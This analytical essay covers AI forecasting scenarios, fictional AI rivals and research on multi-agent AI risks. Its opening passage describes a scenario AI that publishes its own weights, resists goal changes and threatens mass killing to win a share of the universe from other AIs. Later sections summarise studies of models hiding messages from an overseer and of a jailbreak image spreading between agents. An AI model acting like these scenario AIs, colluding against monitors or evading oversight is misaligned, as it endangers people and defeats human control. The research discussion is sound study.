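Agent-4 responds by publishing its own weights online and offering its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it, as do criminal gangs. All the copies have the same goals, so they count as one AI. They stay the same because Veld assumes that Agent-4 has perfected a way to stop anyone from changing its goals. Without that assumption, dozens of governments and gangs could have retrained the model for their own purposes, and far more than three AIs might have been involved by December.

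### Why the weaker side gets three quarters

Elara-3 is loyal to the United States and about to pull ahead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10% and decide to negotiate while they can still make threats. The three AIs agree that Elara-3 can do as it likes with the Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and China's trust.

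The side more likely to lose a war still gets 75% of space, because the two sides have different goals and attitudes to risk. A war would kill people, which Elara-3 badly wants to avoid, and it would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The other two care little about the Earth and expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the American side values a safe Earth at 90 points and all of space at 10, while the other two AIs put all 100 of their points on space. If the American side has a 90% chance of winning a war and gets nothing if it loses, it expects 90 points from fighting, or 86 if the deaths count as a loss of 4. The other side expects 10. Both do better with the deal, which is worth 92.5 points to the American side and 75 to the other. With the deaths counted, Nash's bargaining rule gives the weaker side exactly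 75% of space.

I chose those numbers to fit the split, so they show only that it can be rational. With these numbers, the split depends heavily on the threat. If the deaths counted for nothing, the same rule would give the weaker side 55%. Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore get much of their share by preparing to kill people, and any AI that foresaw such a deal would have a reason to build weapons first.

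The negotiation also depends on Elara-3 believing the threat. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had the weapons they had been trying to hide. Japan had the same problem with Russia in 1904.

The deal stays fragile for months after the AIs agree to it. They need nearly a year to make enough chips for Consensus-1. For the first few months, inspectors enforce the public treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. After that, tamper-resistant devices let auditors check that servers aren't training new AIs, so the connections can be restored and the data centres gradually come back online. The scenario ends in a settlement, but Veld thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war.

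### Fast progress or state power?

In the 2026 scenario, four lines of AI become three because two companies merge, and no AI disappears through a fight or bargain between AIs. A presidential order then removes OpenBrain from the race, but Agent-4 survives. AIs reduce their own number only in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The authors chose a single leading American company mainly because they expect AI to improve quickly. In a passage Culp quotes, Alexander argues that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. In a very fast intelligence explosion, where AIs improve AIs, those few months would become a big gap in capability.

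Culp replies that this doesn't explain DeepCent. If a small delay is fatal, a Chinese company that is months behind should be as irrelevant as the American laboratories the scenario leaves out, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The scenario's figures strengthen his objection. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, China has 10%, and all American companies together have 70%. That leaves 50% for OpenBrain's American competitors, and if five companies shared it equally, each would have as much as all of China.

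State power is a better explanation. Washington can close American laboratories or hand their computers to OpenBrain, but it can't do this to DeepCent without risking a war. On this reading, the number of AIs left depends on how many governments can protect one, which is close to the set-up of *Colossus*. But in the race ending, the White House never carries out its plan to take over the competitors' data centres, and the competitors fade from the story anyway.

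A president might not do it, either, given the political influence of companies such as Google and Meta. Culp points to a passage in *AI 2027* itself, where advisers persuade the president that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He also argues that elite researchers are scarce and new ones take time to settle in, so a company can't simply buy a bigger lead. That would keep the race close early on, but it would matter much less once AIs were doing the research.

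Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions the speed assumption more directly in *My response to AI 2027*. He points out that the leading AI in the story rapidly gains godlike economic and destructive powers. He thinks other people's defences would improve too. If they did, a company or country in fifth place could still protect itself and would have less reason to surrender or merge. He also expects a slower transition than the one in the scenario, and the slower it is, the stronger his argument becomes.

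Kokotajlo has since given another reason to expect a small number of AIs. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything. This is a good argument against picturing millions of independent AIs, at least among the most powerful ones, and also an argument against picturing only two.

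### The difficulty of forecasting many AIs

Veld is unusually open about how he arrived at the ending. He first tried one without Consensus-1, then one where it protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he ended up with something very like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected a real feature of the world or a failure of imagination, since he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario. He also let the deal hold partly because that future was easier to model than a war.

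Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, found the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. In either case, the story could have ended in a duel instead of a settlement. But he took the treaty seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

These comments suggest a third explanation for the pattern, besides drama and truth. It is very hard to work out what many AIs would do to each other. Three AIs form three pairs, each of which might fight or make a deal, while twenty form 190. A forecaster who has to say what happens every month can't follow them all, and neither can people playing a tabletop game in an afternoon. So a forecast may have a small cast even if it isn't meant to entertain. Finding the pattern in forecasts as well as films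 therefore isn't strong evidence that writers have noticed something true about rival powers.

The three deals aren't independent evidence either. The same group produced or helped with all of them, and all three use Consensus-1.

A scenario can also treat the number of players as an assumption. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, which differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. Each has two possible endings. This approach can't show which future is likely, but it makes clear when consolidation is an assumption rather than a finding.

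### A plan with several companies

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that keeps more players. Also called Plan A, it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a verified agreement. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin.

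The plan is closest to a settlement, although governments rather than the AIs make the deal. Life under it changes quickly. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Plan A shows that a scenario can be readable without reducing the field to two companies. It also fits the idea that speed drives the consolidation in *AI 2027*, because slower progress gives trailing companies time to catch up. However, its authors wanted to avoid concentrated power, so they may have kept several companies in the story because they thought the world should have them, rather than because slower progress would lead to that outcome.

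### New films still prefer duels

Two Hollywood sequels of 2025 ended in fights, while forecasters were writing about treaties. In Gerard Johnstone's *M3GAN 2.0*, a military contractor uses the stolen design of M3GAN, a murderous robot doll, to build a robot soldier called AMELIA. When AMELIA turns on its makers, M3GAN's inventor gives M3GAN a new body to fight it. AMELIA tries to reach a much older AI that has been locked away since the 1980s, which raises the threat that the two will merge. M3GAN stops AMELIA with an electromagnetic pulse that destroys both AMELIA and her own body, and a backup of M3GAN turns up at the end.

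This is a duel, and it closely resembles the finale of *Person of Interest*, where the Machine also survives as a copy. The sequel turns M3GAN from villain to heroine by giving her a worse AI to fight. That alone makes a second AI useful to a film studio, regardless of how real AIs would behave.

*Tron: Ares*, directed by Joachim Rønning, begins more like *AI 2027*, with two technology companies racing for the same breakthrough. Both can bring digital objects and programs into the physical world, but they fall apart after 29 minutes. One company, Dillinger Systems, sends its security program, Ares, to get the code that would make them permanent. Ares changes sides, so the company sends his deputy, Athena, after him. Her 29 minutes run out and she disintegrates, while Ares gets the code and lives. This is also a duel, though Ares wins mostly by outlasting her.

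Neither pair of rivals seriously tries to negotiate how to divide what they want. Ares and Athena could both have used the permanence code, and neither would have lost anything by sharing it. A bargaining theorist would call that an easy case, but an agreement would have left the film without a final battle.

Apple ordered a ten-episode television version of *Neuromancer* in 2024. The novel ends with its two AIs merging, so an adaptation that keeps that ending adds almost no evidence about how people now expect AIs to behave. A version in which the AI Neuromancer bargained for its own survival would be more informative.

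## What duels and mergers leave out: many systems in continuing competition

The AI industry in late 2026 looks much more like a population than the start of a duel. On 27 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one point behind. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook both the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, Google released a slightly better model, Gemini 4 Neon, but it ranked third because newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already ahead of it (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

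Which model is ahead also depends on the task. When Gemini 4 Carbon led the index, it ranked first on only four of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was still the better coding agent, and on a test of office work Carbon scored below Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The choice of tests matters too. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53 points in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, Astra led by seven points on a new set of tests.

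Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January at four months. These figures may slightly understate the lag. When Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best open and proprietary models grew from 3 points to 12.

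Each model also runs as many copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, points out that a model is expensive to train but easy to duplicate, so its developer can spread the cost over millions of copies. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both ask Claude to negotiate the rent. The two copies have the same maker but opposing instructions, so they count as two AIs during the negotiation and arguably as one afterwards. Elsewhere, Claude and Gemini may be working on the same spreadsheet for the same employer. The rivalry between Claude and Gemini is almost always two companies competing for customers rather than two AIs fighting each other.

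### Entry and replacement

Duels and mergers only remove AIs. In the real industry, new ones keep arriving and old ones fall out of use without being defeated. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the main open-weight releases since 2023. All four from 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. Those on his list from February to August 2026 came from Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that first appear on his timeline in July 2025. Anyone can still download Meta's first model, but there isn't much reason to.

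Some newcomers build AI models to have something they control, rather than to come first. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Both would still have a reason to build their own models even if a better American one existed.

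Replacement also changes what the surviving AIs are like. Hammond and colleagues note that developers and users keep the systems that do well and discard the rest, which can favour traits that nobody chose. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had populations of Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini agents play a cooperation game. Each player gained by being selfish, but everyone did better if all cooperated. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked. The Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini agents were often below 60%.

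Those models are long out of date, and the averages come from only five runs. Each population also contained only one kind of model, so the experiment can't show whether the cooperative Claude agents would have lasted among agents that exploited them, which is the case that matters most in a real population.

### Shared ancestry

Fictional rivals usually differ in some way that decides the contest, as the Machine and Samaritan do. Real rivals may be more alike, even when they have different brand names. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect most agents to run on a small number of models. These models also share much of their training data, including text that other models wrote.

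*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 would start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though nobody at Meta wanted to copy it. A model deliberately trained on the answers of a competitor's model could pick up far more of its habits, including its mistakes.

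Shared ancestry weakens the main advantage of having many AIs, which is that one can catch another's mistakes. Suppose three AIs check a document and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that miss the same errors, the second and third checkers add nothing, and one error in ten gets through.

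It also helps attackers. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues planted a single doctored image in a network of up to a million agents. The image carried instructions that made an agent ignore its safety rules, and agents passed it on in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. A network of unrelated models might resist better, since an image that fools one may not fool the others.

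Errors can build up even without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles. At first, GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60%. But a human journalist who had to write a humorous version and then one for teenagers would also drop details, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse AIs are at this than people.

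### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the AIs want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What the AIs want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | They fail to act together |
| Conflict | Different things that partly overlap | They miss an outcome that would have helped at least one and hurt none |
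| Collusion | Often different things | They cooperate where people need them to compete |

A destructive duel is an extreme case of conflict. When Colossus and Guardian join forces against their owners, that is close to collusion. But the well-known stories have almost no miscoordination. Even when Colossus and Guardian work out a common language, they never misunderstand each other.

Real models can fail at much simpler tasks. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, the US convention, and another to pull over to the left, the Indian convention. A vision model described traffic scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Both models in that pair were trained to make way for the ambulance, but their rules, though each reasonable,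 were incompatible.

The agents had to act without first agreeing on a rule, and a newer model might well notice which country it was in. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because a more capable AI may be better at getting what it wants at other people's expense.

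### Rivals that meet again

Stories tend to give two AIs one thing to fight over. Most real rivals deal with several issues at once and want to cooperate on some of them. Self-driving cars from two competing firms may compete for the same passengers, but neither firm wants a crash. AI companies compete for customers, but Kulveit and colleagues note that they all have reason to resist some kinds of regulation.

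Competitors in a population also usually meet again, unlike Fearon's gunslingers. A company that loses a contract this week can bid for the next one, so its rivals have to consider how it will respond. This makes cooperation possible, which it wouldn't be in a duel.

Retaliation can also make things worse. A 2024 test called GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues also report, put agents built on 15 language models in charge of shared resources, such as the fish in a lake. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues connect the result to earlier research on such games, where one agent's overfishing often leads the others to take more, until nothing is left. No agent wins, and the lake can end up empty without any agent having that as its goal. The models are old, and the result is weak evidence about agents that have to obey a quota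 and face an inspector.

When retaliation does deter rivals, customers may pay higher prices. Suppose two petrol stations each make €1,000 a day if both charge a high price, and €600 if both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price while the other stays high makes €1,500 a day. If the other takes a day to respond, the cut brings in an extra €500. If software matches the cut within an hour, the extra is about €20. Neither station then has much reason to cut its price, so both can keep prices high without ever agreeing to do so, which is known as tacit collusion.

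Something like this seems to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017. According to the study that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins rose by 28% where there were two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. The larger effect with two stations makes sense, because each extra seller might undercut the others. The study is better evidence than a game because drivers actually paid these prices. But the programs were much simpler than language models, and higher margins don't prove that any program had learned to collude. Pricing programs can also go wrong without anyone benefiting. In 2011, two of them on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both their prices for a biology textbook reached about $24 million.

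Collusion is also the main weakness of the idea that AIs will keep each other in check. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it without a third, acting as overseer, noticing. GPT-2 never succeeded, but GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, with no special training. The researchers had told the models to hide the message, so the results don't show that the models wished to conspire. Still, several proposals for making AI safe depend on one model reporting another rather than cooperating with it.

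### Firms, states and users

Samaritan has its own plans, and Greer ends up serving it. But most AIs today work for a person or organisation, whose goals do a lot to determine how the AIs treat each other. Making every AI loyal to its user wouldn't stop them from clashing, because the users' interests clash. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its owner can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked and half empty, even though no assistant had misbehaved from its owner's point of view.

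Governments decide who can compete. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have changed the number of competitors more than any contest between AIs has.

States may also hand some of their decisions to AIs. In a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. This shouldn't be read as a forecast of war, because the simulated countries had no generals to object or cities to lose, and a model trained on thousands of war stories may treat a war game as another story.

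The simulation does show that adding players doesn't make a conflict go away, since eight countries can have an arms race as easily as two.

### Harm without a winner

In a duel, people lose if the wrong AI wins, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose without any AI winning, or even disobeying.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think this is partly because people vote and shop, but more because these systems need people to run them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies grow and ship coffee for people because people have wages to buy it with. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

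AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' need for people. A company whose staff check every decision will lose business to one that lets AIs decide, and a country without military AI will worry about countries that have it, so each step makes sense for whoever takes it. As AIs take over the work, wages become a smaller part of the economy, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens.

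Governments could tax the AIs and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The state might still treat them well, but they would have lost most of their power to make it do so. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

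A future of many AI systems in continuing competition has no villain and no decisive battle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI disasters, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because every state so far has needed people for something. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a need for taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps governments responsive. But Norway also needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and police officers, and AI might eventually do those jobs too.

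Timing is another weak point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give voters and unions, which still have real power, more time to respond.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, having many competing AIs is no protection, because competition itself pushes people out. More competitors would also make it harder for all of them to agree to stop.

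### The case for many AIs

Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, think many AIs would be much better than one for a different purpose, making major discoveries. Their 2026 paper, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argues that these discoveries will come from diverse teams of AIs rather than from a single superintelligent one.

One of their examples is the stomach ulcer. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused it. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and nearly everyone stopped looking for them. A few researchers kept pursuing the idea, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right. A single investigator, however clever, would probably have accepted the 1954 result and dropped the idea. A varied group searches more widely and takes longer to settle on an answer. It can also let some members take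 big risks while others check the results, which is hard for one mind to do.

Singer and Garzino Demo expect variety among models to help most when the models have different training data and different designs. They accept that copies of one model with different prompts are of some use, but a model that plays devil's advocate against itself still has the gaps in its own training. Competing companies produce some of this variety by accident, but they produce less of it the more they train their models on one another's output.

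They also think that AIs can have the benefits of diversity with fewer drawbacks than people, because models with different training don't irritate each other. This seems hasty, because a team can work badly without quarrelling. The two driving models had different training and didn't quarrel, but they usually failed to let the ambulance through.

The bigger difficulty is applying the argument to safety, which Singer and Garzino Demo don't claim to do. In science, failures mostly waste time and everyone benefits from the best of many attempts, but with dangerous technology everyone may suffer from the worst one. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing something disastrous. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, compared with 1% if there were only one developer.

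That calculation favours a small number of developers only if they are no more careless or tyrannical than the many. It also leaves out what happens after a mistake. If one of 20 systems has bad goals, the other 19 might help contain it, provided they don't share the fault. If there is only one system, nothing of comparable ability can correct it. Which consideration matters more depends on whether a single failure can be fatal. Having many systems looks good if the failure is a bad pricing program, which can't be fatal, but an engineered plague might be, and the other 19 systems may act too late to stop it.

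### Is the competition only a stage?

Someone who expects a single AI to come out on top can agree that all of this describes 2026 but doubt that it will last. Detroit also once had many car makers, and most of them disappeared. Once AIs do most of the work of improving AIs, a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody can catch up, as it does in *AI 2027*.

A steady lag in the rankings doesn't refute this, because the same delay leaves followers further behind when progress is faster. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, while the length of task that closed models could complete half the time was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If that length doubled every month and the delay stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 21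 times as long.

Public rankings also cover only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that kept its best system private could be well ahead without appearing on any list, and its rivals would have no outputs to learn from.

So far, though, the followers have kept up. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. In Mozilla's figures, the open models were improving faster than the closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. Google released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, then returned to the top three with Gemini 4 Argon. A smaller company might not have survived such a long gap.

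This record is decent evidence against the idea that any small lead is already decisive. It is much weaker evidence about a period in which AIs do nearly all the research, because no such period has happened yet. A clearer sign of consolidation would be a lag, measured in months, that kept growing even as progress sped up, or laggards that stopped catching up.

Even if one company pulled ahead, many AI systems might still compete. The company's system would probably run as millions of copies for users with opposing interests, unless the company, the government or the system itself decided otherwise. And even if competition is only a stage before one system wins, it can last long enough to do harm. People could lose most of their influence over the economy in ten years of ordinary competition.
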